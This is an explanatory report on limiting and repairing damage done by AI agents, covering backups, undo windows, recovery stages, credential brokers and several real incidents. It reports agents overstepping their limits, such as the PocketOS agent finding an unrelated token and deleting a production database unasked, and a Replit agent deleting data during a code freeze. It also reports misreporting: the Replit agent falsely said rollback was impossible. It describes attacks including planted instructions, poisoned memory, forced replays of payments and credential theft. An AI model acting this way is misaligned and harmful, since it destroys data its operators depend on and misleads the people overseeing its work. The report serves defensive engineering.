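# Recovering from failures caused by AI agents: credential separation, detection, rollback, reconciliation and patching

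## How an agent's mistake becomes damage, and what recovery means

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling software tools in a loop. It can query a database, edit files, send email or issue a refund, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Some steps are mistakes, and recovery is the engineering that limits the harm they do and repairs it. People who run databases and large websites developed most of the ideas to deal with crashes, bugs and human error, and engineers are now adapting them to agents.

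*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) observes that current safety mechanisms for agents aim almost exclusively to prevent failures in advance. Governments have begun to ask for more than prevention. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). In a passage that the AI company TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". How far recovery can make up for imperfect prevention remains in dispute.

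### The path of a tool call

A language model produces text, and a separate program has to act on it. In the setup described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer gives the model a list of tools and specifies the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a request, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The developer's application runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then responds to the result, and the cycle repeats until its output contains no request. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the operation on its own servers.

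Suppose an employee asks an agent to remove the test accounts from a company's customer database. The model outputs a request to a database tool, containing a deletion command. The application connects to the database using a credential, a secret such as a password or key that a service accepts as proof of permission. The database checks that the credential is valid and that its scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, includes deletion. The database then runs the command and returns the number of rows removed, and the application passes that number back to the model.

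Now suppose the command lacks the condition that picks out test accounts. Every customer's row is deleted, but no component has malfunctioned. The request was well formed, the credential was valid, and the database carried out the command exactly. The deletion is a side effect, a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own memory, and it persists after the conversation ends. Agents have deleted real business data, for example at the software company PocketOS.

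An agent needs credentials to turn a model's text into actions. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for a program that runs agents' actions and can undo some of them, notes that an operator could trivially make an agent safe by giving it no credentials, but the agent would lose its usefulness. Operators therefore grant some. However, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) stresses that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

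Damage tends to grow the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Patil and colleagues point out that a user often sees only the downstream effects of an agent's work, and that further work may build on a wrong result before anyone notices. In the example, a billing program might run that evening, find no customers and send no invoices. This also happens with ordinary software. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, describes how references to missing or corrupt data are copied into other records, and how later changes make it harder and harder to restore from a given backup.

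### Three states to repair

An agent's mistake may leave errors at once in its memory, in the systems its operator controls and in the outside world, and each needs to be handled in its own way.

An agent's memory is usually the easiest thing to restore. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an agent's context and accumulated information its epistemic state, and treats it as always reversible because a program can cut the conversation back to an earlier point. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* documents such a feature. The developer names a request to undo, and the software restores the session's saved values and files to their earlier condition. It omits the undone requests from what it later sends to the model but keeps them in a log for auditing.

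"Always" is too strong for agents that carry information from one session to the next. Google's feature does not restore data shared across a user's sessions or the whole application. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it. Even a perfectly restored memory may be a bad point to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a technically consistent snapshot that contains a document that had failed its checks or a plan whose assumptions were out of date.

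An operator controls its files, databases and configuration, along with anything else whose old contents it has the right to restore. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a security design for agents in which the system saves the state of the affected resource before every file overwrite, file deletion, configuration change or database write. Products in use can cover less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users restore the conversation, the code or both, but it tracks only edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Rewinding does not undo file changes the agent makes by running shell commands, so a project may still be damaged after a full rewind.

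Restoring earlier data may not undo an action that reaches outside systems, because the email is now in someone else's inbox or the payment is in another company's ledger. According to Zhai and colleagues, the sender of a mistaken email can send a correction and a customer can cancel a mistaken booking for a fee, but a settled financial transaction may have no remedy.

An agent's error can spread from the operator's own systems to the outside world while people are still looking for the fault. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performs the recovery already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop. Until a customer orders at that price, restoring an old copy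 of the database row repairs the error. After that, the shop also has an obligation to the customer, which restoring the database cannot settle. Leaked information is worse, since restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

### Backups, undo windows and lost hours

A backup is a copy of data that an operator keeps in case the original is lost. Google uses the word only for copies that engineers can load back into the application, and calls long-term copies that they cannot load back "archives". Replication, which keeps several live copies synchronized, cannot replace backups. It protects against the destruction of one site, but it also applies a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

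A snapshot records a system's data at one moment and is often stored alongside the original. This makes it quick to restore, but the command or credential that destroyed the original may be able to destroy the snapshot too. As a compromise, Google suggests keeping a few days of local snapshots, taken several hours apart, and cheaper copies made every two days and kept for longer.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the agent and its workspace from which a run can resume. Claude Code creates one at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent. By default it deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

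Soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a set delay. The delay creates an undo window, a period in which someone can still reverse the action. Google gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays, and sees little reason to go beyond 60 because most account hijackings and data problems are discovered by then. Soft delete only helps if every deletion goes through it. In Google's experience, the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on unfamiliar deletion-related code, especially programs that process records in bulk. An agent new to a company's code could cause the same kind of deletion.

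Recovery point and recovery time describe how good a particular restoration was. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the corresponding planning targets in its contingency guide for federal systems. The recovery point objective is the moment before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given its most recent backup. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on everything that depends on it becomes unacceptable.

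Suppose a company backs up a database at midnight, an agent deletes it at noon, and engineers restore it from the backup by 3 p.m. The recovery point is midnight, so the company loses twelve hours of data. The recovery time is three hours, during which the service is down. Hourly backups would cut the data loss to an hour or less, and a faster restore procedure would shorten the outage, but neither change would do both.

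Frequent copies have limits too. In an example from Google, exporting a database snapshot takes 40 minutes, so restoring the latest one can lose up to 40 minutes of changes. A full backup of the underlying file system protects against more kinds of failure, but it may take hours to make and about as long to restore.

A mistake that nobody noticed right away would be harder to recover from. If the agent had corrupted the records at 11 p.m., an hour before the backup, the midnight copy would contain the corruption. Engineers who discovered it at noon would have to restore the copy from the previous midnight, 36 hours earlier, or separate the good changes from the bad ones by hand. Google studied 19 of its own recovery efforts and found that the hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

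Even in the simple case, the restored database doesn't match records held elsewhere. It is missing the orders placed between midnight and noon, but customers still have their confirmations and their banks have records of the charges.

### Accident, misreading and attack

Patil and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to send an important email to its user's boss and instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Comparing the request with the action is enough to reveal this kind of accident. A misread instruction is harder to spot because the action fits one reading of the words. "Delete the old accounts" could mean accounts that customers closed years ago or accounts left over from an old billing system, and only the person who wrote it can say which. If the agent misread the instruction, everything else it did on the same reading is also suspect, so fixing the one action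 someone noticed may not be enough.

In both cases, the people doing the repair can assume that the logs are probably accurate, that the backups are intact unless the agent happened to damage them, and that nobody is working against the repair. They can't safely assume any of this when an attacker has manipulated the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

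Google reports that people who hijack ordinary accounts commonly delete the owner's data before using the account for spam. When agents are involved, an attacker can also target the means of recovery. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyzes a scenario of hidden sabotage and recommends assuming that an attack targets the backups, rebuilding from an independently protected source, and denying ordinary agents access to the accounts that manage backups.

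The agent's memory may also be unsafe to restore. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memories that enter during an ordinary interaction and take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, so a checkpoint from last week may already contain one. An attacker can also exploit the restore itself. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* how a dishonest payee could crash an agent just after it makes a payment, so that the software restores the agent to a point before the payment and the agent pays again.

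At first, an operator often cannot tell an accident from an attack, so it makes sense in either case to revoke the agent's credentials and restore from a copy the agent could not reach. These precautions take some time, but recovery may depend on them if the failure was an attack.

### The stages of recovery

The work falls into six stages:

1. Limit: before the agent runs, the operator narrows its credentials and puts backups beyond its reach, so that one bad call can damage only so much.
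2. Detect: a person or a monitoring program notices that an action was wrong, ideally while the undo window is still open.
3. Stop: the operator halts the agent and revokes its credentials, along with any other process that is spreading the damage.
4. Restore: engineers bring back the earlier state from a copy or, where that is impossible, take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment.
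5. Reconcile: staff compare the restored records with independent evidence of what happened, such as bank statements, and correct the differences.
6. Patch: engineers close the path that allowed the failure, whether it was an overly broad credential, a missing check or an ambiguous instruction.

The sequence adapts standard practice in computer security. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) divides incident response into detecting, responding and recovering, and treats protective measures as preparation. Xiao and colleagues apply detection, containment, recovery and eradication to agents, where eradication means writing a new rule that blocks similar actions in later runs. Neither scheme has a separate stage for reconciliation. This report adds one because agents send messages and spend money, and restoring a database to an earlier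 state can remove the records of those actions without undoing them.

Responders have to stop the agent before they restore data, because an agent that still holds a working credential can delete the restored data too. The timing of patching is more flexible. NIST notes that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and advises organisations to share many of their lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for the recovery to finish.

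## What happened when agents deleted real data

Few operators publish what happened after an agent damaged their systems. Five incidents between July 2025 and October 2026 were covered in enough detail to reconstruct. In one of them, the loss of an edited television series, the broadcaster concluded that no agent was involved. In two others, at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the founder wrote a detailed account. Both founders at first believed their recent backups were gone, but both later got their data back.

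### PocketOS: one request to the wrong volume

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to run their reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its live production database with Railway, a cloud provider. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

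In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (Railway's name for a unit of storage), though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a credential that lets one program give commands to another. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

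Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments. Crane calls this reply a confession. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, objects that a language model cannot explain its own reasoning, and that the model produced a plausible answer from the rules and events already in its conversation. This is a good reason not to treat the reply as evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion request itself is not in doubt, since Crane and Railway both published it.

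Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that Railway gave them no way to restrict a token to particular operations or environments, so every token had full permissions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answers that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest available, which covers everything in every workspace its owner belongs to. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

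The Daily WTF went through that process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment. If so, a token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but PocketOS could not have created a token that could manage its production domains without also being able to delete its production data.

PocketOS had also left the token where an agent could read it. ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication, reports that Crane told one critic he had not given the agent access and that the agent had found it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a reply in which he accepted part of the blame: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

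### Three days without the recent data

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post the 30 hours are how long he had waited for an answer. By then, his customers were working again from an old backup. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket.

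The old backup was three months out of date. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, their payment processor. This worked because other companies held independent records of the same transactions.

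PocketOS's restored database also did not match its customer records in Stripe. Rental firms that had signed up in the previous three months had no account in the database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this part of the cleanup to take weeks.

Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, about three days after the deletion, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. PC Gamer reports only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". Such a backup may still have left a short gap in the data. PocketOS would also have had to combine the recovered records with bookings that people had rebuilt or added over the weekend, and Railway's post does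 not explain how that went.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to 24 April, while the OECD's monitor files the case under 27 April. Crane's post supports the earlier date, since he describes a Friday afternoon and places the deletion one day after an announcement Railway made on 23 April.

### Whether the backups survived

Crane reported that the agent's request had destroyed the backups along with the database because Railway keeps a volume's backups in the volume itself. He quoted Railway's documentation ("wiping a volume deletes all backups") and argued that backups stored this way are really snapshots.

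Abdelwahab gives a different account. Besides the backups that customers set up, Railway keeps "disaster backups" of everyone's data at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The older interface that the agent used also applied the deletion to the backups, which made them "look unavailable" to the customer. He does not say which copy Railway restored the data from.

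Both accounts can be largely right. Crane described what a customer could see and use, which no longer included the recent backups, while Railway described what still existed on its own systems. PocketOS could not use the surviving copies for three days because it depended on Railway's staff to find and restore them. But the copies probably also survived because they were separate from the customer's account. The agent held the most powerful token that Railway issued, and its request still left a usable copy.

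An earlier case makes Railway's account harder to assess. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes. In his post on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), he mentions no agent and asks whether the company has any snapshot or backup from before the deletion.

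A Railway employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The employee added that the 48-hour recovery window in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions made through its web dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups, and an automatic message later closed the thread.

Railway therefore knew about the missing undo window and had documented it before PocketOS lost its database. The thread also shows that a person could make the same mistake without an agent. It doesn't explain why one customer was told his data was gone for good while another got his back. If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, it presumably had a copy of the first customer's volume too. The employee may not have known about these backups, or Railway may use them only in exceptional cases. Crane had the advantage of a widely read post and direct contact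 with the chief executive. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the interface that both customers used.

### DataTalks.Club: a snapshot only AWS could see

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform, hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS), held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, deleted all of it with the help of an agent on the night of 26 February 2026, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

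Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the file was still on the old one. The mistake then developed in four steps:

1. With no state file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create a duplicate of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
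2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer in an archive.
3. The agent unpacked the archive into the folder it was working in. Terraform's list now described the live course platform, and Grigorev did not notice the change.
4. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

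The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. Grigorev realised what had happened when the course website stopped loading.

This agent used the same access to Terraform and AWS that Grigorev used himself, so it did not have to search for a credential. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he was running it in a mode that skips permission requests. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new website's setup separate from the course platform, but he had refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He does not blame the agent, and says he would not have made the same mistake by hand because he would have known which state file was in the folder.

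At first he was calm, because AWS made a backup snapshot every night at 2 a.m. But the console, the web page where customers manage their AWS accounts, showed no snapshots. Its event log listed the latest one, but the link to it didn't work. AWS support later confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database.

To get help quickly, Grigorev bought a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS replied in 40 minutes and found a snapshot on its side that he could not see. Staff took most of a day to make it available in his account. Meanwhile, he rebuilt the rest of the platform with Terraform and created an empty database for the restore. He brought the courses back online about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

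Grigorev says the database was fully restored. If the newest backup AWS gave him was from the previous 2 a.m., it would lack anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, but he mentions no such gap. He admits that he had relied on backups without testing the full restore process. He writes that he would have permanently lost the older courses' data if AWS had not kept a copy.

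### Replit: the agent was wrong about its own damage

Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software for the user. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which he had told it to change nothing. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reports that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable", according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*.

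These accounts are second-hand, so some details may be inaccurate. If they are right, the false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data he could still restore. Vanlightly compares the case with one in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted a user's files. He observes that in both cases the agent caused the damage and then failed to repair it.

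At PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit, the first information about the loss was too pessimistic, whether it came from a dashboard, a console or the agent. An operator should therefore try the restore and ask the provider what copies it holds before accepting that the data is gone. Rebuilding by hand can start at the same time, as happened at PocketOS, but the operator should expect to merge the rebuilt and restored data later.

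### The television edit: probably not an agent

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the material, and that many hundreds of days of work were lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, initially confirmed a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement.

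Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the season again, but TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

TV4's conclusion deserves more weight than the original story because it followed an investigation and a named executive supports it. It remains unproven, since the coverage presents no server logs. Some outlets repeated the claim about the agent less carefully. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) opens by stating the claim as fact, although its subheading gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

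The recovery problem was the same whoever deleted the edit. Nobody has reported finding a surviving copy of the finished episodes. The editors can produce the season again from the raw footage, but repeating the work is much slower than restoring a backup.

### Kiro: an outage with no reported data loss

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised on 20 February 2026. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending.

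Amazon disputed the newspaper's account the day after it appeared. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

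The dispute is partly about what counts as the cause. The Stack quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and a senior Amazon employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both statements can be true. An agent using an engineer's role can do whatever the role allows, so Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have limited the damage. However, the agent itself chose to delete the environment, whereas an ordinary script with the same role would have done so only if someone had written that instruction into it.

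The employee also spoke of two outages linked to AI errors. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports the company's more specific statement that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon's public reply does not describe how its engineers restored Cost Explorer, so the case offers little evidence about recovery.

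### The cases side by side

| Incident | Access behind the damage | Speed | Who noticed | What restored it | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's access to a live database | Unclear | Apparently the user, Jason Lemkin | A rollback that the agent had called impossible | Apparently no data |
| Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's role with unexpectedly broad permissions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 13 hours of one AWS service, according to the Financial Times |
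| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The founder's own access to Terraform and AWS | One command | The founder, when the website stopped loading | A snapshot that only AWS could see | About 24 hours of service |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An account-wide token from an unrelated file | Nine seconds | The founder, within ten minutes | First a three-month-old backup and manual rebuilding, then Railway's recovery | About three days without recent records; little or no data in the end |
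| Television edit, October 2026 | Disputed; TV4 found human error and no AI | Unclear | Unclear | New editing from raw footage | The finished edit and the November premiere |

These cases are not a representative sample. They became public because a founder or user spoke out or someone talked to a newspaper. An operator who quickly restores a backup has little reason to publish a post-mortem, and a company that permanently loses data may strongly prefer to keep it private. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point hinted to ITPro, in *Nine seconds was all it took*, that "many more incidents" of this kind are happening quietly inside companies.

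Incident databases also depend heavily on publicity. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from news sources, and the AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS draws on three news reports. Chandler cites a larger count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That category is far broader than data loss, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same months.

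The selection of cases probably also favours sudden damage. A missing database soon stops a service, and both founders quickly noticed that their data was gone. None of the five cases shows how an operator would recover from the kind of slow, unnoticed corruption that led to Google's hardest recoveries.

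## Keeping destructive and restoring credentials apart

The token that deleted PocketOS's database also made the recent backups inaccessible to its founder. Two separations make this kind of loss less likely. The first keeps secrets away from the agent, so it can use a service without being able to copy the key. The second splits permissions between credentials, so the agent's access cannot destroy the backups and only a credential the agent cannot use can restore them. Operators need both, because an agent can misuse the access a key provides without ever seeing the key, and can leak a key even if its permissions are limited.

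### How secrets reach an agent

Most API keys and access tokens are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that lost or misused long-lived tokens have caused many serious security incidents.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and credentials for the Amazon service that ran its AI model. Any program on that machine could have read them. Static keys like these are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens.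 Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

A key that enters the conversation is even harder to contain. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a user pastes a key into a chat, the application may copy it into the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. It is then hard to work out the key's blast radius, meaning all the damage that its theft or accidental misuse could cause.

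### From dummy keys to vaults

In 2024 Patil and colleagues proposed symbolic credentials for GOEX. Before a prompt goes to the model, the system replaces any real secret in it with a stand-in, such as a dummy API key. The real keys take a different route:

1. The user stores them on their own device, in a vault that lists the key for each service.
2. When a request arrives, GOEX looks for the names of services in its text. "Send a Slack message" selects the Slack key and leaves the bank's key in the vault.
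3. The model writes code for the action. For Slack, it receives the location of the file that holds the secret, without the contents.
4. GOEX starts a container, an isolated environment for running code, makes the secret file available inside it and runs the code there.

The model never reads the key, but the code it writes runs where the real key is stored. A manipulated model could write code that opens the key file and sends its contents elsewhere, unless network restrictions on the container block the transfer. Patil and colleagues recommend such restrictions but report no test of whether the design prevents leaks.

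Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar weakness in the first version of the company's hosted agent service. The code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal them. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic used two methods to keep the credentials where the generated code could not access them.

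In Anthropic's system, an agent's copy of a code repository comes with access already set up. When a session starts, a set-up step uses the repository's access token to copy the code into the agent's sandbox and connects Git, the version-control program, to the original. The agent can then download and upload changes without handling the token. However, Git can store a token in plain text in a repository's settings, where any code in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic says the tokens cannot be reached from the sandbox but does not explain how it achieves this for Git.

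For other tools, Anthropic keeps OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude sends its request to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credentials from the vault and calls the outside service. Neither Claude nor the program that runs it receives the credentials. A program like this proxy, which holds credentials and makes authenticated calls for an agent that never sees them, is called a credential broker. Someone who stole the session token could presumably still send requests through the proxy, but would not have credentials to use anywhere else.

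Anthropic reports that the redesign made sessions start faster. It gives no measurements of how well either arrangement protects credentials.

### Brokers that restrict the request

A broker can also refuse requests. Maiti's design puts one in a sidecar, a separate container that runs next to the agent's. To call a model, the agent sends an ordinary request to an address on its own machine. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the response. It also limits how often the agent can call, which destinations it can reach and how much data it can send.

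Maiti writes that the sidecar eliminates the kind of exposure the audit found, but the company was still moving to that design. The newest version of its machines kept keys in files with tighter permissions, so the paper's results from 90 days of operation do not test the sidecar.

A list of permitted destinations is also a coarse control. Railway receives every command at a single web address, so a rule based on addresses cannot distinguish adding a web domain from deleting a volume. The broker has to inspect the contents of each request.

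*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a broker that does this. The agent first registers a session, which the broker ties to the program making the call. The agent then asks for permission to perform one kind of action, such as sending data to a particular path on a particular host. The broker follows policy rules to grant the request, deny it or require further approval. If the request is granted, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session.

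Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that it has not expired, that the agent has calls left and that the message is not a copy of an earlier one. It then compares the request's destination and structure with what the handle permits. It adds the secret only after these checks pass, then performs the action and records it in a tamper-evident log. For commands on remote servers, the broker checks the server's identity and runs an approved command itself. With a strict enough rule on a CapSeal handle for adding domains, the broker would have refused the PocketOS deletion, even if the Railway token behind the handle allowed any action.

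Ganesan's Agent Authenticator replaces shared secrets with private keys where the service supports it. Each agent has a different key for each service, and the key never leaves secure hardware. A separate program signs requests with the key, but only those allowed by a mandate that a person has signed with a passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions and has an expiry date. For the riskiest actions, the program also sends a summary to the person's phone for approval, which covers only that action.

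The software around the model, rather than the model, supplies the service's address from the live connection, so a model tricked into contacting a fake site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one. Ganesan has not built a full version. The paper lists five past attacks as "blocked" or "contained", but these are Ganesan's judgements about a design.

### Tests of leakage and misuse

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that give the agent secrets directly. In scripted web requests that tried to make the agent reveal an API key, both comparison systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked anything in the tests with remote-server credentials. All three completed every legitimate task.

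The experiment also tested whether agents could be made to use their credentials on forbidden hosts or commands. None of the three systems allowed this in any trial. Two of them had no broker, so the result is not evidence that CapSeal, which has one, prevents misuse.

The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 to a remote command. Maiti puts a model's response time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would not notice the added delay.

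In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company, from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs. The vault passed all of them. In the most informative check, code that contained no credential made an authenticated request to GitHub and received a valid answer, so the vault must have added the key along the way. The testers found no secrets in 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually keep credentials. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no key, and OpenAI's servers rejected a request because it had no key.

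These are useful checks of basic function, but the makers chose them and no attacker took part. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test redirects or a destination that an attacker had taken over. In one of their two experiments, the vault also failed to log in to an economic data provider, because the operator had configured it to send the key in a header while the provider expected it in the web address. The vault leaked nothing in that experiment, but the result is weaker evidence because the testers had not shown that the vault was attaching a key at all.

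| Design | Where the secret stays | Other limits on a call | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOEX | A vault on the user's device, then a file in the container | Keywords in the request decide which key to load | None |
| Anthropic, bundled access | The connection made at set-up | The token covers one repository | None on security |
| Anthropic, vault and proxy | A vault outside the sandbox | The session determines which credentials apply | None on security |
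| Maiti's sidecar | A neighbouring container | Destination, rate and size | None; still planned |
| Corvic Security Vault | A vault outside the sandbox | The key goes only to its own service | 16 checks by its makers, all passed |
| CapSeal | A local broker | Host, path, structure, expiry and number of calls | Prevented leaks of web keys; no evidence on misuse |
| Agent Authenticator | Secure hardware | A mandate signed by a person | None; not fully built |

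### What a broker lets through

A broker stops an agent from stealing a key, but not from misusing the access it grants. If PocketOS had put its token behind a proxy that forwarded every request, the agent could still have deleted the volume. Security researchers call a related failure the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that ordinary permissions are too coarse to prevent this. For example, a permission to send email does not specify which task the user approved or who should receive the message.

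Kenney and colleagues rate eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a score of up to 25. In their ratings, a pasted key drops from 25 to 4, but a connection with too many permissions drops only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions, but the reasoning behind them is sound, since a token that can delete data can still delete it when stored in a vault.

A broker also offers little protection if the agent can find another credential. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, and one that can also read the user's files may find an old token and bypass the server, much as PocketOS's agent bypassed the safeguards in Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too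 strong.

Anthropic is wary of relying on narrowly scoped credentials. In its view, narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that assumption becomes less safe as the model improves. Suppose a token can only deploy code to staging, but someone left the production database's password in the staging settings. A weak agent might never notice the password, but a stronger one could deploy a program that reads and uses it.

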